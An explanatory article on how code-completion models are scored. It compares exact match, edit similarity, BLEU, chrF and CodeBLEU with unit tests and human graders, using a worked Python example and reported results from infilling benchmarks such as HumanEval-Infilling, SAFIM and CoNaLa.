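# Scoring open-ended code completion: why string matching understates quality, and how sampling, tests and model judges compare

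## What code completion is and how a completion is scored

Code completion is a code editor feature that proposes code at the cursor while a developer types. Older tools offered a menu of names that would be valid at that point. Current tools use a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text and code to predict what follows, and they propose anything from the rest of a line to a whole function body. The developer accepts the proposal, edits it, or ignores it.

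A completion is the code that the model proposes. The code before the cursor is the prefix and the code after it is the suffix. Some models work from the prefix alone. When the model receives both, the task is called infilling, or fill-in-the-middle. This is closer to ordinary editing, since a developer changing an existing function usually has code below the cursor too. Language models normally write from left to right, so Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, rearranged training documents to teach infilling. They cut each of these documents at random into prefix, middle and suffix, moved the middle to the end, and put a marker in front of each piece. A model trained on such documents learns to write the middle after reading the prefix and suffix, and to produce an end marker once its text joins up with the suffix. In their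 main runs, they rearranged half of the training documents, which did not measurably worsen ordinary left-to-right writing.

Writing a function from a description is different from filling a gap in existing code, although researchers often call both "completion". *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?* (Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2024) counts HumanEval and MBPP, two well-known sets of short Python problems, as completion tasks. In these problems, the model gets the first line of a function and an English description of what the function should do, with no surrounding project code. Each problem also has unit tests, which call the code with known inputs and check the results. In an editor there is often no such description, so the model has to infer the intent from the surrounding code, and the right answer may depend on functions in other files. This matters for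 scoring because a gap in a file usually comes with only the text that used to fill it, without a description and tests to settle what counts as correct.

### Making a test set out of real files

The recorded answer, called the reference, takes almost no effort to collect. Someone deletes a stretch of code from a working file and keeps the deleted code as the answer.

An example is RepoEval, a test set that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *RepoCoder*. They picked Python projects on GitHub that had more than 100 stars, an open licence and their own tests, all created after January 1, 2022, so that the models under study could not have seen them in training. For the first set of gaps, they hid 200 random lines from each of eight projects, 1,600 in all, skipping comments, repeats and lines under five tokens (the word-like pieces into which a program divides code). For the second,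 they hid 1,600 calls to functions that the project itself defines, and for the third, 373 whole function bodies of 3 to 30 lines. Because running tests takes time and computing power, they ran the projects' unit tests only for the function bodies, so the lines and calls have only a reference.

Datasets differ in what code they hide. *An Empirical Study on the Usage of Transformer Models for Code Completion* (2021) removed the last few tokens of a line, one construct such as the condition of an `if`, or a block of up to two statements. On Java code, its best model reproduced the hidden text for 66% of the line endings, 53% of the constructs and 29% of the blocks. Longer gaps are harder to fill and also leave more room to write the same thing differently, and the percentages don't measure the two effects separately.

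### One gap and three answers

Suppose the file contains this, with the cursor on the empty third line:

```python
def positives(xs):
    """Return the positive numbers in xs."""
    
```

The original programmer wrote `return [x for x in xs if x > 0]`, which builds the new list in a single expression (Python programmers call it a list comprehension). That line is the reference. Now take three completions from three imaginary models. The first uses Python's built-in `filter`:

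```python
return list(filter(lambda x: x > 0, xs))
```

The second is a plain loop:

```python
out = []
    for x in xs:
        if x > 0:
            out.append(x)
    return out
```

The third is `return [x for x in xs if x >= 0]`. It incorrectly keeps zero, so `positives([3, 0, -2])` returns `[3, 0]` instead of `[3]`. The first two are correct.

Exact match is the simplest score. A completion gets 1 if its text is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise, so all three completions get 0. A model's score is the average over the dataset.

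Edit similarity gives partial credit:

edit similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer text)

The edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. The buggy line needs one edit, and the longer text has 32 characters, so it scores 1 − 1/32. The `filter` version needs 25 edits and has 40 characters, so it scores 1 − 25/40. The loop has 84 characters and the reference has 31, so it needs at least 53 edits and scores at most 31/84.

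| Completion | Correct? | Exact match | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| `filter` version | yes | 0 | 0.38 |
| loop | yes | 0 | below 0.37 |
| `>= 0` version | no | 0 | 0.97 |

The order is upside down. The only wrong answer comes out far ahead.

Papers compute edit similarity and exact match in different ways, which makes their numbers hard to compare. *From Guessing to Placeholding* (2026) also reports an "edit similarity", but computes it as twice the length of the longest common subsequence (the longest series of characters that occurs in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed) divided by the sum of the two texts' lengths. Under that formula, the same `filter` version scores 0.48 instead of 0.38. Exact match depends on how the completion is processed before the comparison. *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?* (2026) normalises whitespace and then compares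 the whole completion, whereas *CARET* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares only the first generated line that is not a comment.

These two recent studies still use exact match as their main score. The chunking study gives comparability as the reason, since its benchmarks and the earlier systems it compares against all report exact match. Wang and colleagues argue that matching the one recorded line is a fair stand-in for correctness, because a single statement "admits far fewer equivalent forms than a function body".

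### Why valid completions differ

As the example shows, even one statement can be written in more than one way, and many of the differences are trivial. Renaming the loop variable turns the reference into `return [n for n in xs if n > 0]`, which is three edits away and scores 0.90, still lower than the buggy line's score. Python accepts named arguments in any order, so swapping the last two arguments in `open(path, mode="w", encoding="utf-8")` doesn't change what the call does.

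Programmers can also change control flow without changing what the code does. They can negate the condition of an `if`/`else` and swap its branches, and they can usually reorder two statements that do not depend on each other. Hooda and colleagues generate such variants automatically to see whether models make mistakes on them, and run the tests to confirm that each altered program still works. A function body with ten independent either-or choices of this kind can be written in 1,024 equivalent ways.

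Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) catalogue how working model code differs from human code in *Beyond Functional Correctness*. They had five models write ten solutions each to 230 Python tasks from real projects, kept the solutions that passed the tests, and compared them line by line with the human programmer's code. The models wrote functions from descriptions, which allows more freedom than filling a one-line gap. The study found 24 kinds of difference. The most common by far was the choice of library function, which appeared in 54% to 73% of the differing solutions, depending on the model. In one task, the human called the project's own `match_file_by_prefix`, while the models called Python's built-in `startswith`. Comments, blank lines and ways of building lists came next. People leaned towards list comprehensions and models towards conventional construction, which is also how the reference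 above differs from the loop.

A completion can also stop in a different place from the reference. A model may produce the reference exactly and then continue into the next function, which fails a comparison of the whole text but passes a comparison of the first line. Tools also cut completions short on purpose. *IntelliCode Compose* (2020) describes a completion system for Visual Studio Code that ends a suggestion where the model rates several continuations about equally, so that the developer can choose how to continue.

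Completions of whole function bodies vary too much for any comparison of text to be reliable. Wang and colleagues sampled ten completions from a small model for each of 455 function bodies, and in 96% of cases all ten were different. Some of that variety must be error, since the sampled bodies also resembled the reference less than the model's single most likely answer did. For this reason, they restrict their claims to lines and calls.

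### What exact match guarantees

Exact match has one property that makes it easier to reason about than its crudeness suggests. Assume that the reference is correct. Then any completion with the same text is correct too, and the probability of a match splits into two factors:

exact match = P(correct) × P(same text as the reference, given correct)

The second factor is at most 1, so exact match can understate the share of correct completions but never overstate it. In the example, a model that always writes the `filter` version has a first factor of 1 and a second factor of 0.

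A match guarantees that a completion is correct only if the reference is correct. Real files contain bugs, and where the reference is wrong, a model earns credit for repeating the mistake. Any clean-up before the comparison must also preserve the program's behaviour. Indentation carries meaning in Python, so a comparison that ignored all whitespace could treat two programs that behave differently as the same. If only the first line is compared, the guarantee covers only that line.

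Exact match still ranks models correctly if the same share of each model's correct answers matches the reference's wording. If the shares differ, it can rank a worse model higher. For example, a model that is correct 60% of the time and matches the reference's wording in half of those cases scores 30%. A model that is correct 50% of the time but matches the wording in 70% of those cases scores 35%, so it ranks higher despite being correct less often.

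The figures in *Beyond Functional Correctness* show that the second factor varies between models. Among solutions that the researchers had confirmed as correct, 66% of those from CodeLlama-7B, a small open model, differed in style from the human version, compared with 90% of GPT-4's. GPT-4 had more correct solutions, 537 of 2,300 against CodeLlama's 391. But a solution that differs in style cannot match the human text, so at most about 53 of GPT-4's solutions (2%) and 132 of CodeLlama's (6%) could be exact matches. GPT-4's limit is much lower because more of its correct solutions differ in style. The true exact-match rates could be lower for both models, and GPT-4's could even be higher than CodeLlama's.

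Older evidence suggests, by contrast, that exact matching rejects few correct completions. *An Empirical Study on the Usage of BERT Models for Code Completion* (2021) reports a manual check of 1,200 completions that did not match the reference. Only 35 of them (3%) were equivalent to it, often differing by as little as an added pair of braces, and the study concluded that counting exact matches gave a precise picture of the model's performance. The later 2021 study found 3 equivalents among 200 failures of a stronger model. However, those 200 came from the predictions in which the model was most confident, which tended to be very short, and a gap of only three tokens can be filled correctly in few other ways.

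Those results fit Wang and colleagues' argument about single lines, but they are weak evidence about longer gaps or models with habits of their own. *C3-Bench* (2026), a set of Python completion tasks, used several language models to write alternative completions for the same gap and kept those that passed the tests. By contrast, this produced three distinct working versions for more than half of the gaps in the part of the benchmark that has tests.

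### Why partial credit does not repair this

Edit similarity is less strict than exact match, but it lacks exact match's one-sided guarantee. On the example, a model that always wrote `>= 0` would average 0.97 with every completion wrong, while one that always wrote the `filter` version would average 0.38 with every completion correct. An average edit similarity therefore doesn't show whether the share of working completions is higher or lower than that average.

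More sophisticated similarity measures have the same weakness. *CodeBLEU* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples using BLEU, a word-overlap score from machine translation. A function that should return the mean of an array returns the wrong variable and still scores 95 out of 100. A correct function that differs from the reference only in the name of a local variable scores about 70 (the paper prints both 68 and 76). The paper's own measure, also called CodeBLEU, adds a comparison of program structure and raises the second score to the eighties.

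Metrics that compare structure as well as text can still misjudge code. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, Dristi and Dwyer (2025) take a function that tests whether a word reads the same backwards and change one `!=` to `==`. The changed function has a surface similarity of 0.99 to the original, averaged over text and structure, but gives a different answer on every input they tried. A one-line rewrite that compares the word with its reversal scores 0.48 and gives the same answer as the original on all of them. They also examined four published metrics, including CodeBLEU and two built on language models, and found that all four scores rose with surface similarity.

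Edit similarity and tests can rank models differently. On the tasks in *C3-Bench* that have tests, OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the end of 2024, passed 72% and had an edit similarity of 31. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a very small open model, passed only 34% but had a higher edit similarity, 38. The comparison is a little uneven because the prompts include an instruction about how to write the missing code, and only o1 received them in a chat format.

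### What "quality" may mean

So far, "correct" has meant that the code behaves as it should. A developer may also care about two other kinds of quality.

One reason to use edit similarity, and the reason *IntelliCode Compose* gives for adopting it, is that developers will often accept a suggestion that is only roughly right and then fix it. In the paper's example, the suggestion creates one kind of optimiser (the routine that adjusts a model during training) where the programmer had used another. The two lines do different things, so partial credit would be a mistake as a measure of correctness, but it is a reasonable estimate of typing saved.

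Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022) tested that idea in *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* by asking 49 professional programmers to rate model-written solutions to HumanEval problems. Of 213 solutions that failed the unit tests, the programmers rated 90, or 42%, at least somewhat useful. Their ratings of value correlated more strongly with their ratings of the effort a fix would take (0.94) than with perceived accuracy (0.87). Yet passing the tests predicted both value and expected effort better than edit similarity did. For effort, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.48. The number of characters to change is therefore a mediocre guide to the work of repair. In the running example, the fix is one character, but the developer has to notice the bug first.

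The remaining sense is fit with the surrounding code. Projects have their own naming habits and helper functions, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and a completion that calls `startswith` in a project with its own `match_file_by_prefix` may work perfectly and still not be what the maintainer wants. Exact match is useful here when a completion is identical to the reference, because that completion fits as well as the original did. It is a poor measure of fit for any other completion. If the rest of the file used `filter`, the `filter` version of `positives` might suit it better than the line the programmer wrote.

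Researchers have three main ways to depend less on one recorded answer. They can draw several completions for each gap and look at how many succeed, or whether any does. They can put the completion into the program and run the unit tests, which accept any code that works. Or they can have a second language model, called a model judge, grade the completion. *DevBench* (2026) combines all three, with five completions per task, and also reports similarity scores. Tests come closest to measuring correct behaviour, but they check only the inputs their writers included. Wang and colleagues read 1,557 distinct solutions that had passed every test and rejected 286 as wrong.

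## The same infilled lines scored by exact match and by tests

To measure how many working completions exact match rejects, researchers have to score the same completions both against the reference and with tests. Fried, Aghajanyan and colleagues (2023) did this in *InCoder* for an infilling model of the same name. They removed lines from the working solutions supplied with the 164 HumanEval problems. The model received the description and the remaining code and filled the gap. The researchers then checked whether the new lines were identical to the missing ones and whether the completed function passed the tests.

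They built a single-line set by removing each non-blank line in turn, so a function of N lines gives N tasks. They built a multi-line set by removing every unbroken run of lines, which gives N(N+1)/2 tasks. Bavarian and colleagues at OpenAI released HumanEval-Infilling, which contains versions of these sets with 1,033 and 5,815 tasks, plus 1,640 tasks in which the gap begins and ends at random points.

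One of its functions returns the sorted unique elements of a list:

```python
def unique(l: list):
    return sorted(list(set(l)))
```

Python's `sorted` accepts a set directly, so `return sorted(set(l))` produces the same result with less code. It passes the tests but scores 0 on exact match.

### How much exact match missed

Fried and colleagues used InCoder in three ways: writing one completion from the prefix alone, writing ten from the prefix and keeping the one that made the whole function most probable, and infilling with both prefix and suffix in view. They also tested code models from OpenAI. The "missed" columns below give the share of passing completions that exact match rejects, calculated from their figures as 1 − (exact match ÷ pass rate). This formula works because every exact match restores the original solution, which passes.

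| System | Single-line: pass % | Exact % | Missed | Multi-line: pass % | Exact % | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InCoder, prefix only | 48.2 | 38.7 | 20% | 24.9 | 15.8 | 37% |
| InCoder, best of ten | 54.9 | 44.1 | 20% | 28.2 | 17.6 | 38% |
| InCoder, infilling | 69.0 | 56.3 | 18% | 38.6 | 20.6 | 47% |
| code-cushman-001 | 53.1 | 42.0 | 21% | 30.8 | 17.4 | 44% |
| code-davinci-001 | 63.0 | 56.0 | 11% | 37.8 | 19.8 | 48% |
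| code-davinci-002, prefix only | 63.7 | 48.4 | 24% | – | – | – |
| code-davinci-002, best of ten | 71.8 | 52.0 | 28% | – | – | – |
| code-davinci-002, infilling | 87.4 | 69.6 | 20% | – | – | – |

Exact match rejects about a fifth of single-line completions that pass the tests, and between 37% and 48% of multi-line ones. For InCoder's infilling, the share rises from 18% on single lines to 47% on multiple lines. Each additional line is another chance to differ from the reference. If each correct line had an independent four-in-five chance of matching, three correct lines would all match only about half the time.

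The multi-line figures understate the effect of length because a "run of lines" can be one line long. By the formula above, the 5,815 tasks include all 1,033 single-line gaps. If InCoder did equally well on the single-line gaps in both sets, it would pass about 32% of the other 4,782 gaps, which are two or more lines long, and match about 13%. Exact match would miss about three in five working completions on these longer gaps.

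Some of the "missed" completions may be wrong, because almost anything that runs will pass if no test exercises the missing line. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2024) guarded against this in SAFIM, a later infilling benchmark described in *Evaluation of LLMs on Syntax-Aware Code Fill-in-the-Middle Tasks*. They kept a block of code as a gap only if replacing it with a statement that does nothing made a test fail. For conditions, they tried substitutes such as `true` and `false`. HumanEval-Infilling uses every non-blank line without such a filter, so exact match probably rejects a somewhat smaller share of correct completions than the table shows.

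### Newer models

These systems are several generations old. Two papers from 2026 report both scores on HumanEval-Infilling for newer but still small models, with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

*How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses DiffuCoder, a diffusion language model, which starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over many passes instead of writing from left to right. After further training, the model passed the tests on 94.6% of the single-line tasks and matched the original code exactly on 84.2%. On the multi-line tasks it passed 61.9% and matched 37.3%. Exact match therefore missed roughly 11% of the passing single-line completions and 40% of the passing multi-line ones. Both shares are smaller than InCoder's, but the share missed is again larger on multi-line tasks. The researchers gave the model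 the exact length of the missing text in tokens. This probably favours the original wording, because a correct alternative of a different length would not fit, so a model without this hint would likely show a wider gap.

Before this training, DiffuCoder produced 1,033 single-line completions. Of these, 967 passed the tests, and 149 of those that passed (15%) differed from the reference.

*From Guessing to Placeholding* follows one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, through two further stages of training. The first fine-tuned it on developers' recorded edits. The second used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries completions and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. The reward depended on how much editing the completion would need.

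| Stage | Exact match %, both sets | Pass %, single-line | Pass %, multi-line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.3 | 58.0 | 37.5 |
| After fine-tuning | 49.2 | 66.2 | 43.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 51.1 | 83.2 | 59.6 |

Fine-tuning produced nearly all the improvement in exact match, while about two-thirds or more of the improvement on the tests came from reinforcement learning, the last stage. Someone who had only the exact-match scores would conclude that reinforcement learning was hardly worth doing.

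These figures need caution. If every task counted equally, the fine-tuned model's pass rate over both sets would be 47.1%, below its exact match of 49.2%, which is impossible if both scores use the same text. Either the exact-match average weights the two sets differently, or the two evaluations processed the completions differently. Even so, the jump of 16 to 17 points in the pass rates is hard to explain by averaging.

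### Where the completion ends

Models can keep generating past the right answer, so computing exact match requires deciding how much of the output to compare. Fried and colleagues cut the prefix-only completions to the number of lines they had removed, a number that would not be available in a real editor, but InCoder had to stop by itself when infilling. They reported no exact match for PLBART, another model in their comparison, because it outputs code as separated tokens and loses the original spacing. They could still run the tests on its output, and it passed 41.6% of the single-line tasks.

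Later papers differ in how they obtain the code to be scored. *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* (2026) allots 64 tokens to each single-line gap and keeps the first generated line. *From Completion to Editing* (2026) has its model write search-and-replace instructions, so a program must extract the inserted code before comparing it with the reference.

The choice of scoring rule can matter more than the choice of model. *Code2LoRA* (Hotsko, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of adapting a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, to particular Python projects. The model had to complete assertions, the lines in a test that state an expected result. For example, given a test up to `assert total([1, 2]) ==`, it should write `3`. Half of the answers are at most three tokens long.

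Their normal rule removes trailing comments and keeps only the beginning of the output: the first line and, for these short answers, the text up to the first comma or first token. It also evens out whitespace. They then scored the same systems without trimming. On projects absent from training, the results were:

| System | Exact match %, trimmed | Exact match %, untrimmed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.7 | 44.4 |
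| All parameters fine-tuned | 51.4 | 14.8 |
| One shared adapter | 47.4 | 7.5 |
| Code2LoRA | 63.8 | 63.8 |

An adapter is a small set of extra parameters added to a model that otherwise stays fixed. Code2LoRA uses a second network to generate an adapter for each project from that project's code.

Hotsko and colleagues attribute the two collapses to fine-tuned models that keep writing past the short answer. They describe the trimming as generous to the competing methods, which is fair, since Code2LoRA's own score doesn't change. In their figures, Code2LoRA stays first but the original model moves from last place to second, which contradicts their statement that the ranking stays the same. Whether fine-tuning helped or did great damage therefore depends on the trimming rule.

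Both columns can mislead. The untrimmed score is too severe if an editor shows only the first line of each suggestion, because surplus text on later lines then does no harm. But an editor can't determine that the answer should end at the first token. Trimming there could also make a wrong answer pass, since it would shorten `3 + offset` to `3`.

### When a match fails the tests

Trimming and whitespace rules can also let an incorrect completion count as an exact match. For example, Tao and colleagues tested DiffuCoder before any further training by putting the prefix and suffix into a chat message and asking for the missing line. It scored 31.9% on exact match but 17.7% on the tests.

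The clean-up caused this, because their exact match ignored whitespace at both ends of the completion but the tests ran the completion as written. In 175 cases the text matched but the program failed. Of those, 156 lacked the final line break, which often joined the next line of the program to the inserted one, and 19 had the wrong indentation. No such cases occurred when the model instead filled blanks placed directly between prefix and suffix.

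An editor that always added a line break after a one-line suggestion would fix most of those failures. So the pass rate also depends on how the completion is inserted into the file, and the lower number isn't necessarily the better measure of the model.

### Comparing syntax instead of characters

SAFIM parses the code both to find where a completion ends and to avoid requiring fixed wording. To find the end of a block, Gong and colleagues remove lines from the end of the output until the rest is a complete block that fits the surrounding program. Unlike rules that keep only the first line, this does not cut off a correct expression that runs over several lines.

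Where tests are impractical, evaluators compare the syntax of the completion with the reference's. For example, `func(a, b=1, c=2)` counts as equal to `func(a, c=2, b=1)`, because Python matches named arguments by name, not position.

This solves only part of the problem. `func(a, 1, 2)` may also make the same call, but that depends on how `func` is defined, which the call's syntax doesn't show. The comparison also wouldn't recognise that `sorted(set(l))` and `sorted(list(set(l)))` give the same result. Gong and colleagues use syntax matching only for calls to outside libraries, whose effects are hard to test in isolation. Tests score the other 98.25% of SAFIM's 17,720 tasks, leaving about 310 for syntax matching.

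### Why studies still use exact match

The benchmark often determines which score is used. *DreamOn* (2026) reports a pass rate on HumanEval-Infilling and exact match on SantaCoder-FIM, another infilling set, because the official scoring scripts compute those scores. *From Completion to Editing* uses exact match and edit similarity on RepoEval and CrossCodeEval, two sets of gaps in real projects.

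Exact match is especially common in work on retrieval. A retrieval system searches the rest of the project for relevant code and adds it to the model's input. It first has to cut the project's files into pieces, called chunks. *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?* compares four ways of cutting, combined with different search methods, models and size limits, for 864 settings in all, 576 on RepoEval and 288 on CrossCodeEval.

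The researchers say they used exact match to keep their results comparable, and comparability also influenced their choice of models. For each benchmark, they used only models whose developers had published retrieval results on it, so that they could check their own set-up against those results, which a new scoring method would have prevented.

Another reason to compare strings rather than run tests is that it takes almost no machine time. With 3,200 RepoEval tasks and 1,937 from CrossCodeEval, the study's 864 settings require about 2.4 million completions. Even if each test run took only ten seconds, testing them all would take about nine months of machine time.

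Hotsko and colleagues acknowledge the limits of exact match, but say they used it because running the code would require setting up a reliable environment for each of the 604 projects in their benchmark. Exact match also suits their task better than most, since there are few other ways to write an expected value such as `3`.

### When a comparison survives

A retrieval study usually only has to establish which of two systems is better. Exact match still ranks them correctly if it misses the same share of each system's working completions, though it shrinks the difference. Tao and colleagues, for example, trained two versions of DiffuCoder, one with the blanks between prefix and suffix and one with them at the end of the input. On the multi-line set, the versions passed the tests 61.9% and 55.2% of the time. Exact match missed about 40% of the working completions from each, so the lead shrank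 from 6.7 points to 4.2.

Exact match also reverses some of the test rankings in the InCoder table. On single lines, code-davinci-002 choosing the best of ten passed 71.8%, compared with 63.0% for code-davinci-001, but its exact-match score was lower, at 52.0% compared with 56.0%. The table's eight systems form 28 pairs, and exact match reverses three of them on single lines. All three involve code-davinci-002 writing from the prefix alone. InCoder's missed share was about the same with and without the suffix, which is evidence against the idea that a model drifts from the original wording when it can't see the suffix.

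Exact match can also understate a difference between models without reversing it. InCoder's infilling beat code-davinci-001 by 6.0 points on the tests but by only 0.3 points on exact match.

The table suggests a rough safety margin. Among its single-line results, the share of passing completions that matched the reference ranged from 72% to 89%. The higher figure is 1.23 times the lower, so wording alone could give one of these systems an exact-match score up to 23% higher than another's. A larger relative lead must include a real lead on the tests. Other benchmarks will have other ranges, but the margin gives a sense of scale for the chunking study:

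| Exact match % | RepoEval, function calls | RepoEval, lines | CrossCodeEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 34.1 | 43.8 | 9.1 |
| One chunk per function | 42.3 | 51.3 | 24.2 |
| Fixed-size overlapping chunks | 46.2 | 56.9 | 28.4 |

Fixed-size chunks raise exact-match scores by about 30% or more over no retrieval on RepoEval and triple them on CrossCodeEval, gains that differences in wording are unlikely to explain. Their lead over function chunks is only 9% to 17%, which differences in wording could explain. Function chunks scored lower with every combination of search method and model in the study, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but a bias in wording could be just as consistent. Retrieved code can show the model how a project usually writes a call, and a method that shows more such examples could raise exact match without making more completions correct.

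Still, the comparison between chunking methods uses the same model and tasks, so the missed shares are less likely to differ widely. Wide differences are more likely in comparisons between models, and memorisation adds to the problem. The chunking study's models came out between November 2023 and February 2026, after RepoEval, so their developers could have trained them on its projects. A model that has memorised the original line will match it more often than an equally capable model that hasn't.

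## Human graders compared with six text-similarity metrics

Programmers' judgement, like tests, can be used to check a text score. In *Out of the BLEU*, Evtikhiev, Sokolov and colleagues (2022) asked programmers to grade Python code written by models. They then checked, for pairs of models, whether six similarity metrics gave the higher score to the same model as the graders did. The models wrote code from descriptions instead of filling gaps, but the answers in the larger dataset were mostly a single line, as many completions are.

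The researchers, who work at the programming-tools company JetBrains, worried about how papers used such scores. A paper might claim an advance because BLEU had risen from 29 to 30, usually without checking whether the difference could be due to chance.

### How BLEU, chrF and CodeBLEU work

BLEU splits the completion and the reference into tokens and compares their n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. For each n from 1 to 4, pₙ is the share of the completion's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A repeated n-gram counts at most as many times as it appears in the reference.

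BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 if the completion is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the completion. Without it, a model could score well by writing only the few tokens it predicted with high confidence. Papers usually multiply the score by 100.

chrF uses runs of one to six characters, ignoring spaces:

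chrF = 5PR ÷ (4P + R)

P is the share of the completion's runs that occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's runs that occur in the completion, both averaged over the six lengths. The formula gives R more weight, so leaving out reference text lowers the score more than adding extra text does.

Ren and colleagues designed CodeBLEU because BLEU treats code as a flat string of equally important words. Their recommended version is:

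CodeBLEU = 0.1 × BLEU + 0.1 × keyword-weighted BLEU + 0.4 × syntax match + 0.4 × data-flow match

The keyword-weighted term compares single tokens and gives words such as `return` five times the weight of others. For the syntax match, a parser turns each program into a tree. An `if` statement, for example, has its condition and body as branches. The score is the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the completion. Ren and colleagues first remove the tree's leaves, which contain the variable names, so that a harmless renaming doesn't lower the score.

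Because the syntax match removes names, the earlier function that returns the wrong variable still scores a perfect 100. The data-flow term is meant to catch such errors. It replaces variable names with numbered ones and records which variables each variable's value comes from, so returning `x` instead of `y` changes the record.

All three metrics can still reward wrong code. Here are their scores, out of 100, for two of the earlier completions of `positives`, where the reference is `return [x for x in xs if x > 0]`:

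| Completion | Correct? | BLEU | chrF | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return list(filter(lambda x: x > 0, xs))` | yes | 0 | 25 | at most 84 |
| `return [x for x in xs if x >= 0]` | no | 77 | 91 | 97 |

The `filter` version gets a BLEU of 0 because it shares no run of four tokens with the reference, which makes p₄ zero. Some implementations smooth the formula to avoid this. The buggy line has one wrong token out of twelve. It gets full marks on both structural terms because the parser stores the comparison operator as a leaf and the data flow is the same for `>` and `>=`. This gives it the highest CodeBLEU of the three. The 84 for the `filter` version is an upper limit that assumes full marks for structure.

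The study's other three metrics were ROUGE-L, METEOR and RUBY. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order. METEOR matches individual words, including synonyms, and penalises differences in order. RUBY compares graphs of how the parts of a program depend on one another. If it cannot build those graphs, it compares syntax trees or plain text.

### The datasets and the grading

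CoNaLa, the first dataset, consists of questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow with short Python answers. The researchers used 472 test questions and five models: a simple baseline, three versions of a code generator called tranX, and Codex, an early OpenAI code model. In the second dataset, Hearthstone, each task is to write a Python class that implements a card from the game of the same name. It has 66 test cards, and only two models were publicly available for it.

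Graders saw one piece of code at a time, without knowing whether a model or a person had written it, and rated its usefulness from 0 to 4. A 0 meant the code was irrelevant, and a 1 meant it contained something relevant but starting from scratch would be easier. Code rated 2 needed large changes, code rated 3 needed small ones, and code rated 4 solved the problem. Each CoNaLa answer received about 4.5 grades on average. The paper's introduction reports 12 CoNaLa graders, but its breakdown of their experience adds up to 16. On Hearthstone, four people graded everything.

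Five models form only ten pairs, which is too few to estimate how often a metric is wrong. So the researchers made artificial models by replacing 1% to 30% of a real model's worst-graded answers with the best available ones, or its best answers with the worst. This produced about 3,300 pairs of models for CoNaLa and 435 for Hearthstone.

The researchers used paired bootstrap resampling to decide whether one model in a pair was really ahead. This method draws tasks at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until it has a new set of the same size, and then compares both models on that set. After 1,000 such comparisons, a lead is statistically significant if the same model won at least 95% of them. The researchers ran the test once with each metric and once with the human grades, and counted how often the results differed.

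### Where the metrics and the graders disagreed

The five real CoNaLa models already show the problem. The table puts the human grades on the same 0–100 scale as the metrics.

| Score | Baseline | tranX | tranX, more training data | The same, with reranking | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graders | 8.7 | 26.7 | 35.2 | 40.1 | 59.9 |
| BLEU | 12.4 | 28.6 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 33.0 |
| chrF | 17.5 | 28.3 | 31.1 | 32.7 | 42.8 |
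| CodeBLEU | 31.0 | 33.0 | 34.1 | 34.3 | 46.6 |
| RUBY | 43.3 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 46.3 | 57.7 |

The graders rated Codex almost 20 points higher than the best tranX model, but the two have practically the same BLEU score. This is probably because the tranX models had trained on CoNaLa's own examples and could learn how its answers were usually written, whereas Codex saw only three examples in its prompt. RUBY shows no significant difference between the baseline and the third model, although the graders rated the third model four times as high.

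The percentages below give how often each metric disagreed with the graders across all the CoNaLa pairs. "No clear lead" means the metric showed no significant difference between the two models.

| Metric | Lead of 2–5 points | 5–10 points | 10 or more | No clear lead | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 16.2 | 2.8 | 0 | 64.7 | 8.5 |
| ROUGE-L | 12.0 | 3.7 | 0 | 72.0 | 10.7 |
| METEOR | 14.8 | 9.3 | 0 | 81.5 | 14.2 |
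| CodeBLEU | 9.4 | 5.8 | 0 | 80.9 | 16.5 |
| BLEU | 15.1 | 12.0 | 0.6 | 85.5 | 18.0 |
| RUBY | 21.0 | 4.7 | 0 | 85.9 | 19.2 |

The researchers mainly concluded from these figures that, on CoNaLa, a lead of less than five points on any of the six metrics is not enough to say with 95% certainty that programmers would prefer the leading model. When a lead under two points passed the bootstrap test, the metric and the graders disagreed in only 3% to 7% of pairs, less often than the table might suggest. But many leads that small didn't pass the test and are in the "no clear lead" column.

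A five-point lead of one model over another is the minimum to look for, and for half of the metrics it is too small. When the lead was between five and ten points, only chrF, ROUGE-L and RUBY disagreed with the graders in fewer than 5% of pairs, while BLEU disagreed in about one pair in eight. Scores without a clear lead are even less informative, because the graders still preferred one of the models in most of those pairs.

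On Hearthstone, the researchers recommend a threshold of two points. This is hard to accept for BLEU and METEOR, which still disagreed with the graders in about a quarter and a fifth, respectively, of the pairs with larger leads. The Hearthstone evidence is also thin, because all the artificial models there were mixtures of the same two real ones, which the graders could not separate with 95% confidence.

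These percentages depend on how the researchers built the pairs, so they don't predict error rates in other comparisons. But the results undermine earlier evidence for CodeBLEU. Ren and colleagues had asked ten people to rate code and reported correlations with those ratings of 0.97 to 0.98 for CodeBLEU and 0.92 to 0.97 for BLEU, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each correlation uses the average scores of only three or four systems, most of them far apart in quality, and almost any sensible metric will rank a very bad system below a very good one.

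### Why chrF came out ahead

chrF had the lowest overall disagreement on CoNaLa and came second to ROUGE-L on Hearthstone. Evtikhiev and colleagues recommend it as the standard metric, though they do not test why it did better.

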